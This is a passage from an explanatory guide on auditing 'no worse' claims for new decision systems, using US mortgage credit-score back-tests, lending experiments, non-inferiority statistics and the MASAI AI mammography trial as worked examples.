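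Their own trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a judge a risk assessment tool's recommendations in a random selection of bail hearings. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The bounds were narrow enough to show that following the tool automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, for both missed court dates and new violent crime. This was mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

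D'Amour's commentary on this work explains what determines the width of these bounds. With one live system and equal weights, the width is twice the share of cases that the AI would accept and the live system refused. A trial of two live systems narrows the bounds further, because the analyst can take known successes from one group and known failures from the other without counting anyone twice. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from contraction, which uses only the most lenient system for comparison.

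The Wisconsin tool suited this method well because it was mostly stricter than the judge. Among hearings where the judge decided without it, the tool would have required cash bail in 20.7% of cases where the judge did not, and the outcomes of those cases can be checked. It would have waived cash bail in only 9.4% of cases where the judge imposed it, so bounds from that group alone are about 19 points wide. If the two percentages were reversed, as they might be for a tool designed to release more people, the bounds would be about 41 points wide.

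## Re-scored past loans: the dispute over US mortgage credit scores

The US mortgage market is replacing a credit score that lenders have relied on for about thirty years, and most of the published evidence about the replacements comes from back-tests. Lenders sell many of their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that guarantee the loans and package them for investors. For decades, both companies required scores from a single model, Classic FICO, according to *Credit Scores*, a page from their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). The scale runs from 300 to 850, and according to FICO the two companies generally used a cutoff of 620.

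The borrowers in their records are therefore a selected group. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) put the average score of new mortgage borrowers at 742 in 2024, 29 points above the average for all US consumers.

### From one score to a choice of two

Classic FICO's main rival comes from VantageScore, a company that the three large US credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) set up in 2006. In 2018 Congress told FHFA to create a process for assessing newer scores, and in October 2022 FHFA approved VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, FICO's successor to Classic FICO. Both use "trended" data, which track how a borrower's balances change over time, and both can take rent payments into account.

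FHFA originally planned to require both new scores on every loan. National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals* describes internal documents from 2022 in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended approving only FICO 10T. FHFA overruled them. FICO says the documents confirm that its score "won", but key parts of the analysis are still redacted, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was.

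In July 2025 FHFA announced a different policy that let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted the first VantageScore loans from a limited group of lenders in April 2026, and opened the option to all approved lenders on 9 September. That month, 37% of the conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software carried a VantageScore (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). Some of those applications may still have led to loans that lenders sold using a Classic FICO score. In October a 44-year industry veteran was still warning of resistance (Once, 2026, *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*). FICO 10T is further behind: lenders are due to deliver the first pilot loans in December 2027, and FHFA's target for general use is September 2028.

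Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published data so that outsiders can test the new scores. In July 2024 they released VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of loans they had bought since April 2013. In July 2026 they released FICO 10T scores for loans bought from April 2013 to September 2025, and extended the VantageScore file to the same date. Analysts can now compare each loan's outcome with scores that played no part in the original decision. But every loan in the files dates from before April 2026, and until then the two companies accepted only Classic FICO.

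### The claim of 49% more defaults

VantageScore's *Head-to-Head Comparison* (August 2025) reported that VantageScore 4.0 had predicted "up to 49% more mortgage defaults" than Classic FICO in the period leading into the COVID-19 pandemic. The company used Fannie Mae's public file of more than 20 million fixed-rate mortgages made between 2013 and 2023. The paper reported a much smaller advantage, up to 13%, for all types of mortgage loan.

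Tobias Peter and Sissi Li of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, published a re-analysis the next month. They summarised their objections in *FICO isn't the problem. A premature two-score system is*, published in National Mortgage News. Among other things, they objected to how VantageScore combined scores from different bureaus. Each bureau keeps its own file on a borrower, so one model can produce three scores for the same person. VantageScore averaged the three for its own model. For Classic FICO, it used the figure in Fannie Mae's records, which is the middle of three scores or the lower of two.

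Figures published in December 2024 by Laurie Goodman and Jun Zhu of the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, suggest how much the method of combining scores can matter. They ranked borrowers by score and measured the share of all defaults that fell in the lowest-scoring tenth, which is higher for a better model. With each model's ordinary score, the share was 29% for Classic FICO and 30% for VantageScore. With averaged scores, it was 31% and 32%, according to their table, which FICO reprints. VantageScore's share is about 3% higher under either method, but an analyst who compared averaged VantageScores with ordinary Classic FICO scores would report that it was 10% higher.

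AEI's other objection was that the 49% came only from loans made in 2019 to borrowers with a Classic FICO score of 720 or less. Because of the approval cutoff, nearly all of these borrowers had Classic FICO scores between 620 and 720, while their VantageScores ran from 383 to 850, according to National Mortgage Professional's *‘Great Credit Score War’ Heats Up* (2025). AEI repeated the comparison on all 2019 loans. VantageScore (2025) responded in October by switching to the median bureau score but kept the 720 limit. The three sets of results show how much each choice contributed.

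| 2019 loans in the test | How analysts combined bureau scores | VantageScore's relative gain in Gini | Its relative gain in defaults found in the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic FICO of 720 or less | differently for each model | +48.5% | +11% |
| Classic FICO of 720 or less | median for VantageScore | +40.8% | +8.1% |
| All | same method for both | −3.9% | +2.8% |

The top row assumes that the 49% is a relative gain in the Gini coefficient, and that the "11% more high-risk loans" in VantageScore's announcement refers to the riskiest tenth. Both readings fit VantageScore's later figures. If they are right, the headline number did not count defaults. The bottom row comes from AEI's results, which gave Classic FICO 38.5% and VantageScore 37.0% on the measure behind the headline claim. The riskiest tenth contained 32.0% of defaults under Classic FICO and 32.9% under VantageScore.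 Matching the bureau scores removes only about 8 points of the 48.5% gain. Returning the borrowers above 720 to the sample removes nearly all the rest, so VantageScore's October re-run addressed the smaller of the two problems.

The cut has this effect because it removes most of the variation in one model's scores. In the pass/fail example, an equally good new system looks better whether the sample includes only the people the old system passed or only those it failed. The failed group has 200 good and 600 bad applicants, all with the same old score, so the old system's AUC is again 0.50 and the new one's 0.70. VantageScore's sample was cut at both ends, since the approval rule had removed borrowers below 620 and the analyst then removed those above 720.

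Reporting a relative gain exaggerates the effect further. A ten-point rise in Gini is a 25% gain if it starts from 40%, but a 50% gain if it starts from 20%. The cut lowered Classic FICO's Gini, so any difference looked larger in percentage terms.

VantageScore (2025) defended the cut as a stress test, which should focus on the borrowers most likely to default in a crisis. An analyst can pursue that reasonable aim without using one competitor's score to choose the borrowers. The test could instead use loans with small down payments or high monthly debts, which would also be vulnerable. It could also be run twice, once on borrowers with a Classic FICO of 720 or less and once on those with a VantageScore of 720 or less. If VantageScore led in both, the cut could not explain its lead.

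### The other comparisons

Several other organisations have compared the scores. FICO published a white paper on FICO 10T and Classic FICO in July 2025. On 4 May 2026 the actuarial firm Milliman released Glowacki and Huff (2026), *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics*, which compares FICO 10T with VantageScore 4.0. Two weeks later Glowacki and Huff issued a second paper, on first-time buyers. At about the same time, VantageScore publicised what it called a "first-of-its-kind independent study" by the non-profit Prosperity Now, which described the work in *Credit Models Rank Risk Similarly but Differ in How Risk Is Segmented*.

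| Study | Loans | Measure | Result | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Institute | Fannie Mae, 2013–2023 | Share of defaults in the lowest-scoring tenth (ever 90 days late) | Classic FICO 29%, VantageScore 30% | A housing finance forum |
| AEI | Loans made in 2019 | Share of defaults in the riskiest tenth | Classic FICO 32.0%, VantageScore 32.9% | Disputed |
| FICO | FICO's own credit files, weighted to resemble Fannie Mae's loans of 2016–2017 | Share of defaults in the lowest-scoring tenth (90 days late within 24 months) | Classic FICO 43%, FICO 10T 51% | FICO |
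| Glowacki and Huff | Six snapshots of credit bureau data | Three measures of predictive power | FICO 10T ahead of VantageScore on all three | FICO |
| Prosperity Now | 44.7 million Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, 2013–2023 | Ranking, and default rates by score band | Both models rank borrowers consistently | No funder named in the announcement |

Neither company accepts the other side's studies as independent. VantageScore's *Missing the Mark* (2024) says that FICO is a paying member of the forum that funded the Urban Institute's work, and that VantageScore is not. VantageScore also says that FICO has sponsored AEI events, but offers no evidence that FICO paid for the re-analysis. Milliman discloses that FICO commissioned its papers.

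Sources with different interests report fairly similar leads for VantageScore over Classic FICO in the riskiest tenth. Figures from both the Urban Institute and AEI show VantageScore capturing about 3% more defaults there, and the company VantageScore quotes JPMorgan analysts who found that its model captured 2–4% more loans that were ever delinquent. A 3% lead means finding about 329 of every 1,000 defaults in the riskiest tenth instead of 320. The models are even closer across the wider range of borrowers. In the Urban Institute's table, the lower-scoring half of borrowers accounts for 80% of defaults under Classic FICO and 79% under VantageScore.

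AEI calls the lead small, while VantageScore calls it enormous, given the size of the mortgage market. FICO calls the Urban Institute's figure a "minimal predictive improvement", but says in the same white paper that each generation of a score typically improves on the last by 2.5–5%, and that even an improvement of up to 5% is meaningful to lenders. By FICO's own standard, a 3% lead, if real, would be typical of a new generation.

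The announcements about Prosperity Now's study show why an auditor should consult the organisation that did a study rather than a company that publicises it. VantageScore says the analysis found that VantageScore 4.0 "consistently better rank-orders" risk and separates risk 41% better under stress. Prosperity Now says in its own release that VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO both rank risk consistently and differ mainly in how they divide borrowers into score bands. It does report an advantage for VantageScore during the pandemic, when many borrowers could pause their payments, which temporarily kept defaults out of the records. The borrowers whom VantageScore rated safest defaulted less often afterwards than those whom Classic FICO rated safest.

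VantageScore (2026) announced on the day of Milliman's first paper that its score is also more predictive than FICO 10T. The announcement gives figures for how many people each model can score, but none for accuracy, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had not yet published their FICO 10T data. FICO's evidence is stronger on this comparison, despite its sponsorship. Selecting the loans with Classic FICO should have put FICO 10T at a disadvantage, because the two models share much of their design, but FICO 10T still outperformed VantageScore's model in Milliman's tests.

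There is also some doubt about which version of VantageScore 4.0 analysts have been testing. In August 2022, nearly two years after submitting the model for approval, VantageScore announced that it would stop using records of medical debts. FICO asks whether the scores in the public data come from the model before or after that change. VantageScore expected the change to have minimal effect on a large segment of the population, but an auditor should still confirm that the model used to re-score past loans is the one lenders will use.

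### Whether survivorship helps only Classic FICO

VantageScore concedes that the public data contain only loans that Classic FICO allowed into the market, but argues that this "survivorship bias" creates an advantage "to only Classic FICO". But when scores are compared on ranking power, the bias that Hand and Adams demonstrated favours the new score.

In a white paper, FICO estimated the size of the effect for its own two models. It used the K-S statistic, the largest gap between the shares of good and bad borrowers who fall below any one score. If the gap is largest at a cutoff that fails 20% of good borrowers and 60% of bad ones, the K-S is 40. FICO started with the credit files of people who took out conforming mortgages (those that meet Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards) between April 2016 and April 2017. It then reweighted the files so that the distribution of Classic FICO scores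 matched Fannie Mae's data, which left almost nobody below 620.

| | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Classic FICO | 52.0 | 44.3 |
| FICO 10T | 57.0 | 52.7 |
| FICO 10T's lead, in points | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| FICO 10T's lead, relative | 9.7% | 18.8% |

The selection nearly doubled the new score's relative lead, although neither model had changed. FICO argues that VantageScore 4.0 probably gains at least as much, because it resembles Classic FICO less than FICO 10T does. If so, a VantageScore lead of under 3.3 K-S points would mean that it is the weaker model. The reasoning is sound about the direction of the effect, but FICO had no VantageScore data and could not measure its size for that model. An auditor can conclude that VantageScore's 3% lead in the riskiest tenth is probably too high, but not by how much.

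FICO's own headline claim, that FICO 10T finds 18% more defaulters than Classic FICO, has the same flaw. It comes from the reweighted sample, where the selection favours FICO 10T. FICO then compares this 18% with the Urban Institute's 3.4% for VantageScore and calls its own improvement "five times better". The two figures come from different loans and follow-up periods, so the ratio means little.

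VantageScore's reply is stronger on coverage. If someone was refused a mortgage they would have repaid because Classic FICO scored them at 600, that loan is missing from the data, so no back-test can count the refusal as a mistake. VantageScore may well be right that there are many such people. But the data also leave out people whom Classic FICO rightly excluded and VantageScore's model would accept.

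VantageScore overlooked this gap in one of its August findings. The company reported a default rate of 6.5% among borrowers at its 620 tier and 10.1% among "those excluded", and concluded that its score "both reduces risk and expands access". The excluded borrowers seem to be people whom a VantageScore cutoff of 620 would have turned away. Their default rate is known only because they received mortgages, so they are swap-outs. The borrowers at the 620 tier also received mortgages under the old rules. The comparison supports the claim of reduced risk, but it includes no swap-ins, so it doesn't show how people would perform if the new score gave them access.

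### Thirty-three million newly scored people

VantageScore's claim about access rests mainly on people who have no Classic FICO score. FICO gives a score only if a person has had at least one account open for six months and at least one updated in the past six months. VantageScore's rules are looser, and the company says it can score 33 million more people. It has estimated that nearly 5 million of them are ready for a mortgage, representing $1 trillion in possible lending. In May 2026 it said that nearly 10 million of the 33 million score 620 or higher.

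FICO's *Getting More Americans Into Homes Is the Goal* replies that very few of these people want or could obtain a mortgage. It divides them into groups using VantageScore's own research:

- 24 million have stopped using credit. Fewer than 4% of them apply for any credit product.
- 7 million have only negative entries on file, such as debts in collection. None scores above 570 under any model.
- 2 million are new to credit and will qualify for a FICO score within six months of opening their first accounts.

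FICO adds that nobody in the 33 million has a VantageScore of 700 or more. If that is right, all of the nearly 10 million people whom VantageScore counts above 620 score between 620 and 699, a range in which the cutoff and the accuracy of the score matter a great deal. The low application rate also gives good reason to doubt that all 5 million people who could qualify would become borrowers, though some may not apply because they expect to be refused.

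Another of FICO's arguments is weaker because it is itself subject to survivorship bias. FICO points out that of nearly 2 million mortgages made between September 2024 and September 2025 and acquired by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, only 1,388 (0.07%) lacked a Classic FICO score. But lenders made those mortgages under a system built around Classic FICO, so the figure can't show how many people without a score would have applied or qualified under different rules.

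Some people whom FICO can't score have obtained other kinds of credit, so there is some data on how they repaid it. *Assessing the Risks* (2024), a paper by the consultancy Kroll on FICO's website, followed people who opened a new account between May and October 2018. By April 2020, 28% of those without a FICO score had fallen at least 90 days behind on an account, compared with 13% of those with a score. Kroll also compared people with similar predicted risk, using an experimental score that FICO had built for the unscored group. At the same score, people in that group still fell behind more often, by 9 to 15 percentage points in the lower score bands and by less in the higher ones.

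This is better evidence than a back-test because it uses real outcomes for people the old score didn't cover, but it is limited as evidence about mortgages. The results are for FICO's experimental score, and VantageScore 4.0 might rank the same people better. Kroll explains that the accounts include every type of credit because so few unscored people had been able to get a mortgage that their results would not represent future lending. The 28% also covers only people whom some lender accepted, and those whom every lender refused may be riskier.

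Independent research supports part of FICO's case. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that an earlier VantageScore model, 3.0, predicted default less precisely for groups that lenders have traditionally under-served. The main cause was sparse credit files rather than a badly fitted model, so the paper concludes that more advanced prediction technology can't fix the problem. A new model can score a nearly empty file, but a reliable score would require more information, such as rent payments, which help only if someone reports them to the bureaus.

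According to FICO, VantageScore 4.0 also gives lower scores to people who have never had a mortgage. In FICO's analysis of 4.7 million loans to first-time buyers, 33% would move to a worse price tier under VantageScore. The share rises to 63% with a 20-point deduction that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used in their pilot to align the two scales. These are a competitor's calculations, and a lender can still use Classic FICO for such a borrower, but they suggest that a rise in total approvals could hide losses among first-time buyers.

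### Choosing the more favourable of two scores

Letting lenders choose a score for each loan can add risk even if both scores are equally good. In the pass/fail example, a third of the applicants each system passes are bad. A lender that can use either system for each applicant will accept everyone passed by at least one, which is 960 good applicants and 640 bad ones. The bad share therefore rises from 33% to 40%. No back-test of one score against the other would show this, because the extra risk comes from the rule for combining them.

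In 2022, FHFA wrote that requiring both scores would prevent lenders from selecting loans to the buyer's disadvantage, "because lenders will not be able to choose". Its present policy lets lenders choose the scoring model, but they must use the same one for every borrower on a loan. FHFA says it will develop safeguards as appropriate.

The scores differ enough for the choice to matter. AEI found that a borrower with a Classic FICO of 720 might have a VantageScore anywhere from 660 to 800. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, told *Mortgage Professional America* that the company had seen perhaps thousands of people with scores like 642 on FICO and 708 on VantageScore. He said that difference saves a borrower thousands of dollars in fees. A loan originator quoted by Once said borrowers with long credit histories can see the reverse.

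VantageScore says Prosperity Now's study shows that fears of such "gaming" are a myth. According to VantageScore, loans with a high FICO score and a low VantageScore turned out to be much riskier, while loans with a high VantageScore and a low FICO score had "the same risk on average". The first finding supports the concern, because a lender can sell one of those riskier loans on its Classic FICO score, and the buyer will not see the VantageScore that would have given a warning. Prosperity Now's summary, *From Scores to Signals*, is more cautious. It says that the models classify only a small share of loans differently, and that outcomes for these loans vary.

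Since the end of September 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have aligned their upfront fees for the two scores. This simplifies pricing, but the same number may not mean the same risk on both scales. In *Understanding the Risks of Multiple Credit Scores in Mortgage Lending*, a paper on FICO's website, Rossi (2022) built three artificial scores from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and adjusted them so that equal numbers meant equal risk for loans made in 1999–2004. On loans from 2005–2007 and 2008–2010, equal numbers no longer meant equal risk. The simulation shows that an adjustment based on past loans can stop working when the economy changes. It used neither company's actual model, so it can't predict how far VantageScore and Classic FICO will diverge.

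### What loans made on the new score could show

The public data don't show the default rate of the swap-ins, because they contain only loans made under the old rules. The July 2026 release added more of these loans, so it didn't fill the gap. AEI makes the same point about pricing, since investors have no history for loans that lenders would have refused under Classic FICO but would approve under VantageScore 4.0. Bureau records can fill a little of the gap, because some people below the cutoff borrowed through other mortgage programmes, though often on different terms.

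Loans sold on a VantageScore since April 2026 can begin to provide the missing outcomes. A loan is commonly counted as bad if it falls 90 days behind within 24 months, so results for the first limited group will start to arrive in spring 2028, and results for loans made after the wider opening will follow that autumn. The first FICO 10T pilot loans would not reach 24 months until December 2029, more than a year after FHFA intends to make that score generally available. Earlier missed payments may give some warning but are a weaker guide to lasting default.

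An auditor needs the default rate on the swap-ins alone, rather than on all VantageScore loans, because most VantageScore borrowers might also have qualified with Classic FICO. Identifying the swap-ins requires both scores for every loan. FHFA's 2022 plan would have recorded both automatically. Current policy requires lenders to deliver only one, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have to add the Classic FICO scores afterwards, as they added VantageScores to their older loans.

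With both scores on file, the most useful comparison would be between borrowers with the same VantageScore, say 660, who fall on different sides of the old Classic FICO cutoff. If those below the cutoff default no more often than those above it, the cutoff was excluding them without good reason. If they default much more often, Classic FICO detected a risk that VantageScore misses, and the claim of equal risk is false for the people it was meant to help.

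This comparison needs a large number of swap-ins. If 54 of 900 swap-ins default, the estimated rate is 6.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 7.6%. With 10,000 swap-ins and the same default rate, the interval would narrow to about 5.5% to 6.5%. The results would also apply only to applicants whom lenders accepted after looking at income, debts and the value of the property, and only to the economic conditions of those two years.

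The model may change before the results arrive. *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T* (Finkelstein, 2026) reported that VantageScore released version 5.0 in July 2026, two months before all approved lenders could use version 4.0 for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If lenders switch to version 5.0 before 2028, the first repayment records for the swap-ins will reflect a version that lenders are already replacing.

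## Controlled experiments on newly accepted cases

A lender can accept some declined cases at random to learn how such cases turn out, which past records can't show. In the running example, suppose the lender draws 100 of the 900 swap-ins by lottery, lends to them, and sees 6 default. It can then estimate that between 2% and 13% of all 900 would default, which puts the new system's overall default rate between about 3.5% and 4.9%. From the records alone, the lender could only have placed that overall rate between 3.2% and 16.8%.

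The lottery removes both problems that can make reweighting fail. The lender knows exactly why each of the 100 got a loan, so no unrecorded judgment can have influenced the choice. Every swap-in also had some chance of selection, so only bad luck can leave out a type of applicant. The chances don't have to be equal. A cautious lender could accept one in two of the safer-looking swap-ins and one in ten of the riskier-looking ones, with each applicant in a group having the same chance. It would then need to record these odds and count each borrower from the safer-looking group twice and each from the riskier-looking group ten times.

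### Monedo's unscored loans

Kozodoi and colleagues had data from such an experiment. Monedo, a German lender formerly called Kreditech, made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Of the 39,579 applicants it accepted as usual, 39% fell at least three months behind on payments. It also lent to 1,967 applicants without scoring them first, and 66% of those fell behind. The second rate is 1.7 times the first. The running example used the same ratio to estimate a default rate of 11% for declined applicants, but both ratios come from the same lender, so they don't confirm each other.

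The 66% covers everyone who applied, including people Monedo would have accepted anyway. Kozodoi and colleagues put the lender's usual acceptance rate at 20–40%. If that is right, roughly 73% to 84% of the loans to people it would have turned away went bad. The file's ratio of about two accepted applicants to every rejected one can't be the true ratio among the people who applied, because more than 100% of the loans to rejected applicants would then have had to go bad to produce the 66%.

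Because the outcomes of the 1,967 loans were known, the researchers could check how well other methods would have predicted a scoring model's performance on all applicants. Testing the model only on accepted customers gave an AUC that was off by about 0.12 on average, a large error. Reweighting the accepted customers gave an average error of about 0.13. The researchers' own Bayesian method, which draws possible outcomes for the rejected applicants from their estimated risk, was off by about 0.01.

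That method took its estimates from the lender's existing scores. This may have worked well because Monedo approved loans automatically, so it had few unrecorded reasons for its decisions. In the researchers' simulations, the method became less accurate when staff overrode the scores, but it still did better than testing on accepted customers alone.

The researchers also trained a model with each method and tested it on the unscored loans to see whether reject inference produces better models. The last column gives the average share of bad loans if the lender accepted the best-scoring 20–40% of applicants.

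| How the model treated rejected applicants in training | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Counted them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit (a Heckman-type model) | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| The researchers' own method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the standard methods made little difference, and some made the model much worse. Parcelling worked best with a factor of 1, which added no extra risk for applicants Monedo had declined. The researchers' own method, which labels only rejected applicants whose outcomes it can predict with some confidence, cut bad loans by less than two percentage points. Kozodoi and colleagues estimated that better training was worth about $3 per loan and better evaluation about $29, assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount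 owed on each default.

*Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003), an earlier study using a different lender's data, also found that missing outcomes harmed testing more than training. The data included outcomes for applicants whom the lender would normally have rejected. A model trained only on accepted applicants classified people almost as accurately as one trained on everybody. But in simulations where lenders accepted only low-risk applicants, testing the models on the same kind of applicants overstated their performance, sometimes by a very large amount.

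### Lending to marginal applicants in South Africa and Manila

Monedo's experiment shows how the loans performed but not how the borrowers fared. To learn whether a loan helped or harmed someone, researchers also need to know how similar people fared without one, so they must randomly accept some applicants and refuse others.

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, ran a controlled experiment with a South African lender that charged 200% a year on four-month loans. In late 2004, its loan officers sorted 1,492 rejected first-time applicants into 705 they considered clearly uncreditworthy and 787 they considered marginal. A computer then randomly assigned 325 of the marginal applicants to be approved and the other 462 to remain rejected. The experiment did not deny a loan to anyone who would normally have received one.

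Of the marginal borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of first-time borrowers approved in the ordinary way. The company still made an estimated profit of $32 on each marginal loan, less than on its ordinary loans. Adding the marginal loans to the ordinary ones would have raised the overall rate of incomplete repayment from 23.6% to about 24.1%. A claim of "the same default rate" would therefore have been slightly wrong, although the experiment was too small to settle the point. The company made only 172 marginal loans, so their true rate of incomplete repayment could have been anywhere from about 22% to 35%.

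Those 172 loans were not a random sample of marginal applicants either. The computer told the officers to make 325 loans, but they made only 53% of them. Because their pay depended partly on repayment, they presumably chose the applicants they trusted most, so making all 325 loans might have produced more defaults. An auditor who reads that a company "randomly approved" cases should ask how many of the approvals took effect.

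Karlan and Zinman avoided this problem when they studied the borrowers by comparing everyone assigned to approval with everyone assigned to rejection, whether or not they got a loan. Six to twelve months later, the people assigned to approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and 6 points less likely to have someone in the household go hungry. They also reported somewhat more stress. Only about half of them had received a loan, so the effects on actual borrowers were probably about twice as large.

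These results make it harder to treat default as the harm to avoid. The extra loans went unpaid more often than ordinary ones, but people who were offered them did better on average than those who were refused. That average could still hide serious harm to the 49 or so borrowers who didn't repay in full.

A second experiment gave weaker results. For *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank near Manila that lent to small business owners at about 60% a year. The bank's software scored applicants from 0 to 100, rejecting everyone below 31 and approving everyone above 59. It approved applicants scoring 31 to 59 at random, with a probability of 60% in the lower half of that range and 85% in the upper half. Loan officers didn't know that any approvals were random. Of the 1,272 random approvals, 72% led to a loan.

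The borrowers' businesses tended to shrink, with owners employing fewer people. Profits may have risen, mainly for men, but household income showed no clear change, and sense of well-being, if anything, fell slightly. The Manila bank lent to business owners, while the South African company lent to people with jobs, and the loan terms also differed. So an auditor can't assume that the benefits in one market will appear in another.

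The Manila experiment also shows why someone should check that staff followed the random assignments. The researchers dropped one branch after audits revealed that an account officer there had found the software's files and altered the assignments and the application data.

### Cases far below the cutoff

Both experiments covered only borderline applicants. The South African officers excluded 705 of 1,492 rejected applicants, or 47%, and the Manila bank never lent to anyone who scored below 31. Karlan and Zinman warn that their Manila estimates may not apply to people clearly above or below the approval threshold.

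The running example shows how misleading it could be to extend such results to applicants with lower scores. Suppose the lender sorts its 4,000 declined applicants by their old scores into four bands of 1,000, and the bands would default at 6%, 9%, 12% and 17%. The average is the 11% estimated earlier. If the lender ran a random experiment in the top band, it would find a default rate of 6%, just low enough to support the claim of an unchanged overall rate. But a new model that ranks people differently may take its 900 swap-ins from all four bands. If it took equal numbers from each and was no better than chance at choosing within them, 99 would default, nearly twice the limit of 54.

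The new model may be much better than chance, but an experiment in the top band wouldn't test that. The lender needs to sample randomly from the people the new system would accept, however low their old scores were. If the lender considers some of them too risky even for an experiment, it has no evidence for including them in the claim.

### How to test for "no worse"

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to show that harm hasn't risen. It checks whether the data contradict an assumption of no difference, so a small experiment will often find "no significant difference" even when there is one. Suppose a lender approves 40 swap-ins and 4 default. That 10% rate isn't significantly higher than the old system's 4% by the usual standard, but the true rate could plausibly be 20%.

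Non-inferiority testing puts the burden of proof on the new system. For the running example, it works as follows.

1. The lender chooses the harm and the people to measure. Here, the harm is default, and the people are the swap-ins.
2. Before making any loans, it sets the non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in harm that still counts as "no worse". The swap-ins can default at up to 6% without raising the overall rate of 4%, so the margin is two percentage points.
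3. It assumes that the new system fails, meaning that 6% or more of swap-ins would default. The data have to disprove this.
4. It decides how much risk of error to accept. A common choice is a 5% chance of passing a system whose true rate is 6%, and an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of passing one whose true rate is 4%.
5. It calculates the number of loans it needs, makes them to randomly chosen swap-ins, and waits for the results.

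The number of loans is approximately:

n = [1.645 × √(0.06 × 0.94) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² / (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 770

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. With 770 loans, the new system passes if no more than 35 borrowers, or about 4.5%, default. A result of 5.5% would be below the 6% limit but wouldn't pass, because a system with a true rate of 6% could too easily produce it by chance.

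The required number of loans depends heavily on how far the swap-ins' true default rate is below the limit. If the true rate is 5%, the system will pass a 770-loan test only about three times in ten, and the lender would need about 3,300 loans to restore the 80% chance of passing. Even 770 is most of the 900 swap-ins in the example. A small lender could spread the test over several years of applications, but a proper test might cost it almost as much as adopting the new system.

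Choosing a margin means judging how much harm is acceptable, and the margin's wording can hide its size. *Annual versus less frequent mammographic surveillance*, a British trial of 5,000 women who had had breast cancer surgery, used a margin of three percentage points for survival, which would allow 30 more deaths from breast cancer per 1,000 women. A Swedish screening trial allowed a 20% increase in cancers that appear between screening appointments. Such cancers are rare, so this means about 0.35 more per 1,000 women. An auditor should convert any margin into a number of people before deciding whether it is reasonable.

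Researchers have a reason to avoid mixing up the groups in an ordinary trial, because it makes a real benefit harder to find. In a non-inferiority trial, the same mistake makes the two systems look more alike, which helps the new one pass. For example, if a lender's 770 "swap-ins" included 200 people whom the old system would also have accepted, the default rate would probably fall for that reason alone.

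### Harms that don't appear in the test

Some harms are so rare that a reasonable test may not contain any. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p shows that, if no harm occurs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A developer that tests an AI model on 300 requests and sees no harmful answers can say only that the rate is probably below 1%. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 requests without a harmful answer. Even a model with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of passing this test. With one failure in n requests, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 47,000 requests to support the same claim.

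The rule also applies only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand slightly reworded versions of 100 questions provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate questions. The limit covers only harms that graders notice, so if they miss half of the harmful answers, the true limit is twice as high.

### A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is a good model for testing a claim that a new system does more without added harm. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. MASAI tested whether software could reduce this work without causing radiologists to miss more cancers.

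Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination with a score up to 9, and two read each of the 7% with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

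*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found, the false positives and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

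| | With AI (53,043 women) | Standard reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

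Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and only seven more false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the rate under standard reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that the upper limit had to be below 1.20, so the AI method passed, but narrowly. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. By the usual formula, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20.

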